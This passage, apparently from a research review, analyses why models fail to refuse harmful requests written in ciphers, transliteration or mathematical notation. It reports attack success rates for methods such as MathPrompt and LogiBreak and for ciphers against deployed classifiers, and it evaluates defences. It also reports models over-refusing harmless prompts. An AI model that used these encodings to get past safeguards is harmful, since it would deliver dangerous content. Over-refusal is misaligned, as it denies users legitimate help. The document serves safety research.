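At the gate's layer, enciphered prompts looked much like harmless ones. The models mostly tried to decode the text or solve it as a puzzle instead of refusing. In Phi, the signal rose above the harmless level again at layers 24 to 29, too late for the gate to use. The model may recover the meaning after the point where it would normally start to refuse, but Frank doesn't conclude this because the late rise could also come from processing the cipher's form.

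To test whether the rest of the refusal mechanism still worked, Frank copied the gate's activation from the plain prompt into the model while it processed the enciphered one. Phi then refused 58 of 120 prompts, compared with none under the cipher alone, according to an automated count that no human checked. Qwen still refused none, even when Frank restored up to ten heads. But by the same count, Qwen had refused only 9 of the 120 plain prompts, so there was little refusal to restore.

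The result for Phi suggests that the later stages can still produce a refusal when they receive the right signal. It doesn't show that Phi understood the cipher, because the copied activation already carried information from the plain prompt. The result is also a poor guide to mathematical prompts. A substitution cipher hides every word until the model decodes it, but a set-theory problem normally has readable English labels, so there is no obvious reason the model would recognize its meaning only after the gate.

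### Testing comprehension without asking for a response

A model's response doesn't reliably show whether the model understood the request, because it may refuse a request it can't read or give an irrelevant answer to one it understands. Bin Safi (2026) tested comprehension in ways that give the model no opportunity to refuse, in *Recoverable but Unused*.

The study used ten open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and three surface encodings:

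- Arabizi, the informal way that many Arabic speakers write their language in Latin letters and digits.
- ITRANS, a fixed scheme for writing Hindi in Latin letters instead of its native Devanagari script.
- Leetspeak, which replaces some letters of English words with digits.

Each of the ten models received 200 harmful requests from AdvBench in each of the three native scripts and the three rewritings. The average refusal rate fell from 93.2% in Arabic to 25.4% in Arabizi, from 92.5% to 31.8% when the Hindi requests were rewritten, and from 98.0% to 47.8% when the English ones were.

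In the main comprehension test, Bin Safi gave a model a rewritten request and four possible meanings, then measured the probability it assigned to each answer letter. The three wrong options were the most similar requests in the set, so a model couldn't succeed by recognising the topic alone. Because small models often favour a particular letter, each question appeared four times, with the correct answer in a different position each time. A model also had to match a text with an exact copy of that text. Bin Safi excluded the six of 18 combinations of model and rewriting that failed this check.

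Qwen3-4B chose the right meaning for Arabizi in 78.5% of trials. It refused 5% of the Arabizi requests, compared with 94% of the same requests in Arabic. In all 12 valid combinations, models identified the meaning more often than they answered or refused the request. The gaps ranged from 22.0 to 80.5 percentage points.

Options in Arabic could have helped a model match sounds instead of meanings, so Bin Safi repeated the Arabizi and ITRANS tests with options in English. Scores were mostly lower but still well above the 25% expected from guessing. Guessing also inflates the scores themselves. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4, so

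k = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

The table applies this correction to the Arabizi results. The last column covers the same 50 requests.

| Model | Correct, Arabic options | Correct, English options | English, corrected for guessing | Engaged with the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.5% | 56.5% | 42% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.5% | 63.0% | 51% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 63.0% | 51% | 16% |
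| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.0% | 50.5% | 34% | 20% |
| Gemma-3-4B | excluded | 56.0% | 41% | 32% |

After the correction, the gap between recovery and engagement remains large for the Qwen models but is much smaller for the other two. It disappears for Llama-3.1-8B on ITRANS, where the corrected recovery score is 29% and the model engaged with 32% of requests. Bin Safi's claim that recovery always exceeds engagement therefore no longer holds, though the general pattern does.

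Choosing among four meanings is also easier than working one out, because the correct answer is among the options. Another test avoids this problem by having six models convert ITRANS back into Devanagari. For at least 97.5% of the requests, five of them produced text with at least 50% character-level similarity to the correct version. That shows they could undo the encoding, but a model can convert letters without understanding the sentence.

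### What replaced the refusals

Most of the drop in refusals didn't lead to harmful help. The table shows how Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the responses, averaged across the ten models. "On topic" means the response addressed the request without refusing, whether or not it was harmful.

| Response | Arabic | Arabizi | Hindi, Devanagari | Hindi, ITRANS | English | Leetspeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
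| Refusal | 93.2% | 25.4% | 92.5% | 31.8% | 98.0% | 47.8% |
| On topic | 5.6% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 8.7% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Off topic | 1.2% | 64.2% | 1.4% | 57.5% | 0.1% | 51.8% |
| Unusable | 0.1% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A check for refusal phrases would have counted all the off-topic text as successful jailbreaks. A judge from another model family found specific, usable harmful content in 116 of the 12,000 responses (1.0%). Bin Safi's figures for each model imply that 50 of these were among the 6,000 responses to rewritten requests (0.8%) and 66 were among the 6,000 responses to ordinary native-script requests (1.1%). On average, rewriting the requests removed most refusals without increasing harmful responses.

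The responses stopped after 96 tokens, roughly a paragraph, so some may have been cut off before they reached anything specific. In a smaller run with a 256-token limit, 11 of 750 responses to rewritten requests (1.5%) contained harmful content. Even 256 tokens is short for detailed instructions, but length is unlikely to be the only reason so few responses were harmful, since most were about something else.

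Understanding a request and refusing it were only loosely connected. Models refused 18% of the rewritten requests whose meaning they had identified and 8% of the others. Across the ten models, however, those that more often gave relevant responses to harmless Arabizi also refused harmful Arabizi more often (a correlation of 0.96). Bin Safi concludes that the weaker models could recover the meaning when asked about it, but failed to when they simply had to respond.

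### Asking the model to decode first

If models skip the decoding when they process a request normally, making it a separate step should restore refusals. Bin Safi tested this on five models with 50 requests for each rewriting. Each model first rewrote the request in its native script and then received its own version as a new request. The table averages the refusal rates over the five models.

| Rewriting | Sent as it was | Decoded by the model first | Original native-script request |
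|---|---|---|---|
| Arabizi | 22% | 24% | 93% |
| ITRANS | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| Leetspeak | 51% | 59% | 99% |

Refusal rose in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and rewriting, stayed the same in one and fell in three. Seven of the rises were at least 22 percentage points. The other four were 6 to 10 points, or three to five requests, and could be due to chance. The best result was for Gemma-3-4B on ITRANS, where refusal rose from 34% to 86%. On Arabizi, refusal by Qwen3-4B fell from 6% to zero. The largest fall was for Llama-3.2-3B on Leetspeak, from 74% to 42%, because the model decoded the text badly and then responded to its own mistakes.

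Better decoding generally restored more refusals (a correlation of 0.62), as Bin Safi's explanation predicts. But decoding also returns the request to a script that refusal training covers, as well as making the model recover the meaning. It would therefore restore refusals just as well if they were tied entirely to familiar scripts. The off-topic responses are better evidence against that explanation, because a model that understood a request but lacked the training to refuse it should have answered it.

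### Refusals without the usual direction

Bin Safi also computed refusal directions from native-script requests and removed those directions while the models responded to rewritten requests. If the same mechanism produced refusals in both forms, removing the directions should have made the models comply with the rewritten requests they had refused.

Removing the Arabic refusal direction often stopped models from refusing Arabizi prompts. It eliminated 45%, 72% and 100% of refusals in three Gemma models, while removing a random direction eliminated none. On Leetspeak, removing the English direction eliminated 29% of refusals in Gemma-2-9B and none in Llama-3.2-3B, though both models read Leetspeak well. A refusal direction from one language usually worked on another, so a change in input alone doesn't explain the failure on Leetspeak. These two models apparently refuse Leetspeak partly through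 a mechanism that the English direction doesn't capture. The evidence is weak, since removing that direction eliminated only 22% to 30% of Llama's refusals even in plain English.

Another experiment copied the final activation for a native-script request into the model as it processed the rewritten version. Copying the activation from an unrelated harmful request restored refusal about as well as copying it from the matching one. The activation at that position therefore seems to carry a general signal to refuse rather than the content of a particular request. This is another reason not to treat the refusals Frank restored in Phi as evidence that Phi understood the cipher.

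Bin Safi also compared sparse-autoencoder features between the native and rewritten versions. Rewriting changed many features, but as much for harmless requests as for harmful ones. If the same is true of mathematical encoding, a large shift like the one Bethany and colleagues measured would not help explain why refusals fail.

### How far this explains mathematical prompts

Bin Safi's results best fit a version of the "recovered but not acted on" explanation, at least for small models and unfamiliar spellings. The models could identify the meaning but didn't use it to refuse or to help. The results fit the missing safety data explanation less well, because a lack of refusal training alone should have produced many more harmful answers. According to Bin Safi's summary, *Minionese*, which covered 18 languages, also found that the refusal mechanism stays intact but isn't triggered. The summary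 also describes a 2026 study by Aziz and colleagues, in which models still represented requests as harmful when they were written in languages with little training text, but stopped refusing them.

MathPrompt and the later reformulations often produced harmful help that addressed the original request, so off-topic answers can't explain their success. The failure Bin Safi describes is more relevant to low scores, such as Vicuna's on quantum notation or those of small models on Chinese formulas. Those models might have identified the request if asked what it meant.

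The results on disguised English are a better guide to the successful mathematical prompts. They suggest that a model may understand a reformulated request and even detect some of the harm, while the refusal signal stays too weak to make it refuse. But this is only an analogy. Reformulation also presents the request as a problem to solve, and none of these studies measured whether that strengthens the model's tendency to answer. In the nearest work on encoded text, Zhang and colleagues used probes to try to explain why the harm gap shrinks under look-alike letters, but withdrew the attempt.

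Llama 3 8B would be a good model for a direct measurement, because its weights are public and set-theory problems succeeded on it 59% of the time. Researchers could measure how strongly its activations point along the harmfulness direction, written H here, for harmful and harmless requests in both forms, and compute

share retained = [H(harmful, maths) − H(harmless, maths)] / [H(harmful, plain) − H(harmless, plain)]

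The harmless requests are needed because mathematical notation may shift every activation, whatever the content. Computing the same ratio for the refusal direction would show whether refusal weakens more than recognition of harm. If both ratios were near zero, a multiple-choice test of meaning could help show whether the model had failed to understand the request or the harm direction had only tracked alarming words.

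These experiments don't establish what happens in frontier models, because the largest model tested has 72 billion parameters and outsiders can't measure activations in GPT-5 or Claude. Stronger models read encodings much better, so they should give fewer off-topic answers, but they could give refusals or harmful help instead. Bin Safi's largest model, Gemma-3-27B, refused 74% of Arabizi requests, more than any other model, but also had the highest rate of specific harmful content in Arabizi, at 4.0% (8 of 200 responses).

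Many frontier models also reason at length before they answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) therefore computes refusal directions from both the end of the prompt and the reasoning tokens. Measuring only at the end of the prompt could miss a refusal that forms while the model works through a proof and identifies the proof's subject.

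## Deployed safeguards and attempts at repair

When a model can interpret a symbolic request but fails to refuse it, developers can intervene at four points. Most direct tests on mathematical prompts used older filters and reminders, so the evidence for newer defences comes largely from tests on other kinds of jailbreak.

| Where the defence acts | What happens | What has to go right with a mathematical prompt |
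|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Developers add harmful and harmless examples in more forms | The training carries over to notations that the examples lack |
| Reasoning before the answer | The model compares the request with a written policy | The model works out what the problem is about and applies the policy |
| Restated input | A model puts the prompt into plain language, and a filter or the assistant checks the result | The restatement keeps the harmful part |
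| Output | A filter reads the answer | The answer is readable and the filter recognizes the harm |

### Filters and reminders tested on symbolic prompts

Bethany and colleagues ran MathPrompt on two Gemini models with Google's adjustable filters on their default settings, and again with the filters off. The default settings block content with a medium or high estimated probability of being unsafe. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the attack success rate was 75.0% without the filters and 74.2% with them, a difference of one question in 120. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, it was 73.3% without them and 65.8% with them, a difference of nine questions. If the models gave the same answers both times, which greedy decoding makes likely, the filters stopped about 1% of Pro's harmful answers and 10% of Flash's.

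Bethany and colleagues infer that the mathematical form got the prompts past the filters. That may be true of a filter that checks only prompts. But HarmBench's classifier could identify the answers as harmful, so a filter that also checked answers could have caught them. Google's default settings may instead have been lenient towards harmful text of any kind.

Peng and colleagues tested two defences against LogiBreak. One was Llama Guard 3, an open safety filter from Meta, which classified about 36% of the prompts as safe.

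If the filter and the models failed independently, the attack's success rate against a model behind the filter would be 0.36 times its rate without the filter. Averaged over five models, this predicts 22.6% with GPT-4 as the judge, close to the measured 24.6%. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the prediction is 29.0% and the measured rate was 26.0%. These results show little sign that the prompts that got past the filter were also the most likely to get past the models, which is encouraging for layered defences.

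The filter caught 64% of the prompts, but this figure is harder to interpret because Peng and colleagues did not test the filter on harmless formulas. When Zhang and colleagues tested the same filter, it blocked 61% of harmless requests written inside a program, so it may have caught Peng and colleagues' prompts partly because of their form.

The other defence added a safety reminder to the prompt, instructing the model to respond responsibly. The table shows percentage success rates over five attempts.

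| Model | Phrase rule, no defence | Phrase rule, reminder | GPT-4 judge, no defence | GPT-4 judge, reminder | GPT-4 judge, Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 82 | 17 | 48 | 6 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78 | 81 | 62 | 44 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88 | 90 | 75 | 25 | 27 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82 | 76 | 66 | 27 | 25 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82 | 74 | 63 | 26 | 27 |

With the reminder, Llama 3 8B began to refuse. DeepSeek-V3 kept answering without any stock refusal phrase, but GPT-4 rated far fewer of its answers as harmful. Peng and colleagues write that only Llama 3 8B improved substantially by GPT-4's ratings, but in their own figures the share of answers rated harmful fell by 37 to 50 points for three other models. With the Llama judge, the share fell by 31 to 44 points for those three, so the improvement is probably real.

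The reminder's effect is some of the better evidence that the larger models had understood the formulas. A reminder contains no information about logic, so a model that couldn't read a formula couldn't remove the harmful part of its answer. The reminder may instead have made the models vaguer about every formula, which a run with harmless formulas would have tested.

### Training on more forms

If refusals fail because the training data lacks a notation, the obvious repair is to add harmless and harmful examples written in that notation. This kind of training helped the small model in Wu and colleagues' experiment, but it still refused fewer than half of the reworded harmful requests.

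It is unclear whether training on one formalism protects against another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted set-theory problems much better than logic problems, so resistance to one doesn't guarantee resistance to the other. Training that doesn't target encodings may still leave models weaker on encoded requests than on plain ones, since Tülu's later training stages improved its harm gap about equally on both.

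### Reasoning about a written policy

Ordinary refusal training gives a model examples of requests to refuse and leaves it to infer the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method, used for the company's o-series reasoning models, that teaches the rules directly.

OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without safety data. It then puts the relevant part of its safety policy into each prompt, has a model reason about the request and answer it, and uses a grader to select good examples. Before fine-tuning on these examples, OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts, so the model has to learn the policy well enough to recall it. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards responses that score well with a grader that has access to the policy.

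Reasoning before answering could help with encoded prompts because the model may write out what a request means. The request is then in plain language, which refusal training covers best, and the model can compare it with the policy. In an example published by OpenAI, its o1 model receives a request in a simple cipher, with added instructions meant to make it comply. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the request, identifies the attempt to trick it, recalls the rule against helping with illegal activity and refuses.

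OpenAI also claims that the method generalizes strongly to safety situations outside the training distribution. The example shows that o1 can handle an encoded request in this way, but not how often it does. A cipher is also a favourable case, because the model must decode the text before it can do anything with it. By contrast, a model can prove that G ⊆ W without writing that G is a set of guests, so its reasoning about a mathematical problem may never include the plain sentence that the policy applies to.

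In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's tests used jailbreaks essentially designed for models without deliberative alignment training. Attacks that target the reasoning itself may work better. The underlying model may also limit what this training can achieve, since *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in such models to the base model.

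*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a later test that put 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations, to OpenAI's own models and to Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The two companies had relaxed some external safeguards for the exercise. The reasoning models resisted most attempts, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did clearly worse. OpenAI's o3 failed mostly on prompts in Base64 or similar encodings, a few translations into rare languages and some combined attacks. Encodings thus remained a weakness, though a fairly small one, in a model trained to reason about policy.

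That test also shows how hard it is to rank models on such prompts. After checking many of the errors by hand, OpenAI concluded that most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models came from mistakes by the automated grader. The grader often failed to recognize refusals that were polite or offered an alternative.

The closest evidence for mathematics comes from GPT-5, which OpenAI presents as a success for reasoning-based safety techniques. In *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding*, GPT-5 gave harmful answers to set-theory and logic problems based on HarmBench about half as often as GPT-4o mini. Reasoning may well have contributed, but the two models also differ in ability, other safety training and input filtering.

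### Restating the request in plain language

Developers can also move the decoding into a separate step, so that it happens whether or not the model would have done it. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, start from a standard of consistency. If two inputs have the same meaning, a safe response to one should guarantee a safe response to the other. They don't try to train a model on every form. Their guardrail converts each prompt into plain English, a form that safety training covers well, and works as follows:

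1. A model rewrites the prompt as a plain English instruction, without answering it.
2. The assistant responds to the rewritten prompt.
3. If the assistant refuses, the user receives the refusal. If it doesn't, the assistant answers the original prompt.

The third step would be useful for mathematics because the assistant works from the original, so a clumsy restatement can't spoil the answer to a harmless proof exercise.

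Broomfield and colleagues tested the guardrail on GPT-4o with the two kinds of image-based attack that had worked best against that model, and with harmless prompts in the same formats. They compared the guardrail with Nvidia's widely used NeMo Guardrails.

| System | Attack success rate | Harmless prompts wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% |
| GPT-4o with NeMo Guardrails | 7% | 42% |
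| GPT-4o with the rewriting guardrail | 6% | 17% |

The two guardrails stopped about the same share of attacks, but the rewriting guardrail caused far fewer false alarms. The harmless set contained only 90 different prompts, so the rise from 13% to 17% could be due to chance. The rewriting guardrail also takes a lot of computation. Each harmless prompt requires a rewrite and two responses, and Broomfield and colleagues recommend using a rewriting model at least as capable as the assistant.

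They did not test mathematical prompts. A cipher hides only one original text, but a mathematical problem has several correct restatements, and only some of them mention what makes a request harmful. Given the set-theory problem about the guests, a rewriting model might return "Show that every guest is greeted", which is what a filter needs. It might also return "Prove that one set lies inside another", which is just as accurate but doesn't reveal the subject.

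*Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* proposes a similar defence for mathematical prompts. A moderator model would translate the symbolic input back into ordinary language, and a standard filter such as Llama Guard would check the translation instead of the encoded prompt. How well this works depends on how closely the translation matches the meaning of the original request. The researchers call the defence a conceptual proposal and have not measured its feasibility, its overhead or how well it resists attackers who know about it.

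A rough calculation shows how much depends on the decoder. Let a be the attack success rate without the defence, d the share of harmful problems that the decoder restores, and q the share of restored requests that the filter blocks. If these are independent, the new success rate is

a × (1 − dq)

Set-theory problems succeeded about 60% of the time on GPT-4o mini, and Llama Guard 3 blocked 94% of plain harmful requests in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. At those rates, decoding 90% of the problems into plain requests before Llama Guard 3 screened them would reduce the success rate to about 9%, while decoding half would reduce it to about 32%. Bin Safi's decode-first test suggests that the share successfully decoded could vary a lot, since decoding restored many refusals for ITRANS and almost none for Arabizi.

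The May study also suggests flagging prompts with an unusually high density of mathematical symbols, but its own results count against this. Sentences with many symbols scattered through them hardly ever worked as jailbreaks, so a density check would stop many prompts that pose no threat, as well as a lot of math homework.

### Checking the answer

Most people can't use a harmful answer they can't read, so the templates in MathPrompt and the later reformulations request more than a symbolic solution. The harmful part of the answer usually comes back in ordinary language. An output filter can therefore catch it by recognizing harmful English, which its training data probably covers better than anything else, without having to interpret set theory.

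HarmBench's classifier received the original request in plain English along with MathPrompt's answers. A real filter would not have that request, so it would be harder for it to detect harmful answers. The case for filtering answers is also weaker for ciphers, because the answer may be in cipher too.

The best-documented filters of this kind come from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers. They began with a constitution, a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. A model used the list to generate harmful and harmless examples, which the researchers varied by translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques. To block something new, they can change the list and generate new data without retraining the assistant.

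The output classifier works while the assistant is still writing. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer at the first token k for which

P(complete answer is harmful | first k tokens) > threshold

When a model answers a mathematical prompt, an output filter could allow the symbols and intervene when the text turns to dangerous content.

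The researchers first invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a jailbreak that extracted answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. But the prototype refused too many ordinary requests to be practical. A later version, which these people did not attack, was built to block information about chemical weapons. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds excluded from its training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It increased refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

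Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could still obtain answers that looked harmless unless read with the prompt. Their replacement, an exchange classifier, reads both together. This should also help with mathematical prompts. If an answer refers only to "the members of W", a filter needs the prompt to determine that W is the set of people who are greeted.

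The version they built for production has two stages. The first is a linear probe that reads the assistant's own activations as it writes. It costs almost nothing because the assistant has already computed them. Only when the probe's score is high, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, does a separate classifier read the exchange. The final score is then

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

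where each z is a score that increases with the estimated probability of harm. The two make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone. A probe is an interesting option for symbolic prompts, because it might detect harm that the model has recognized but hasn't written down. It also isn't the kind of filter that the theorems about fast external filters rule out.

The table compares four designs. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

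| Design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The cost certainly fell. The three newer designs had too few jailbreaks to rank them, but together they had eight in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the older design's rate.

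Both of Anthropic's studies concern classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many requests in HarmBench and JailbreakBench are about other things, such as fraud or disinformation, which these classifiers aren't meant to block. Even a perfect weapons classifier would therefore leave much of the measured success of mathematical prompts unchanged.

Cunningham and colleagues describe filters at OpenAI in which a fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns a dangerous subject and calls a slower classifier only if it does. The fast classifier might mistake a dangerous prompt written in mathematical notation for ordinary mathematics and let it pass. If it also checks the answer, it could still detect the subject when it appears there in plain words.

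### Known jailbreaks against a deployed classifier

Zhu and colleagues tested the 28 jailbreaks from their accuracy study against Anthropic's deployed biology classifier. They applied each jailbreak to 25 harmful biology prompts, collected responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and counted the exchanges that the classifier did not block.

| Jailbreak | Exchanges not blocked | Accuracy lost on harmless questions |
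|---|---|---|
| Most of the 28 | Close to 0% | Varied widely |
| Complex ciphers | 52% to 92% | About a third |
| One prompt injection | 84% on two of the three models | 10% to 14% |
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack | 92% to 100% | Less than 5% |

An exchange that the classifier didn't block wasn't necessarily a success for the attacker. If a model misread a cipher and wrote something irrelevant, its answer contained nothing for the classifier to block. Such answers may account for some of the 52% to 92% of complex-cipher exchanges that weren't blocked, which would also fit the large loss of accuracy.

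The ciphers seem to involve a trade-off between getting past the classifier and getting a good answer. The automated attack shows that this trade-off isn't inevitable, and Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on lost accuracy as a safeguard. They optimized the attack against Anthropic's own classifiers, so its result is close to a worst case.

For a classifier that processes the whole exchange, a plain English answer about biology should be easier to classify than an answer in cipher, so mathematical prompts would probably do worse against it than the complex ciphers did. This is only a prediction, since none of the 28 jailbreaks is a mathematical reformulation.

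### False alarms on ordinary mathematics

Honest users of formal notation almost certainly far outnumber attackers, so even a low rate of false alarms would affect many of them. Suppose that one mathematical prompt in 10,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 64% of the harmful ones, as Llama Guard 3 did with LogiBreak, but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Out of a million prompts, it would block 64 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones.

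Anthropic's production system does much better overall. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic over a month, including any requests it was right to flag. But this is an average over all subjects and doesn't show the rate for mathematics. If 1% of traffic were in formal notation, the system could flag as many as 5% of those prompts without exceeding 0.05% overall (0.0005 / 0.01 = 0.05). The real rate is probably far lower, since few proofs resemble instructions for making weapons. Still, rates do differ between subjects. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifier did.

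Models can refuse harmless prompts even without a filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69% of harmless prompts in the unusual image formats that Broomfield and colleagues used. A model trained or reminded to be wary of formulas could also refuse proof exercises, but the studies of mathematical prompts did not test this.

Output checks have an advantage here, because the answer to an ordinary exercise contains nothing harmful, whatever notation the student used. A prompt check has to infer the user's purpose, and an unusual form can easily affect that inference. Output checks are most likely to cause trouble for people whose mathematics concerns a restricted subject, such as researchers who model the spread of a disease.
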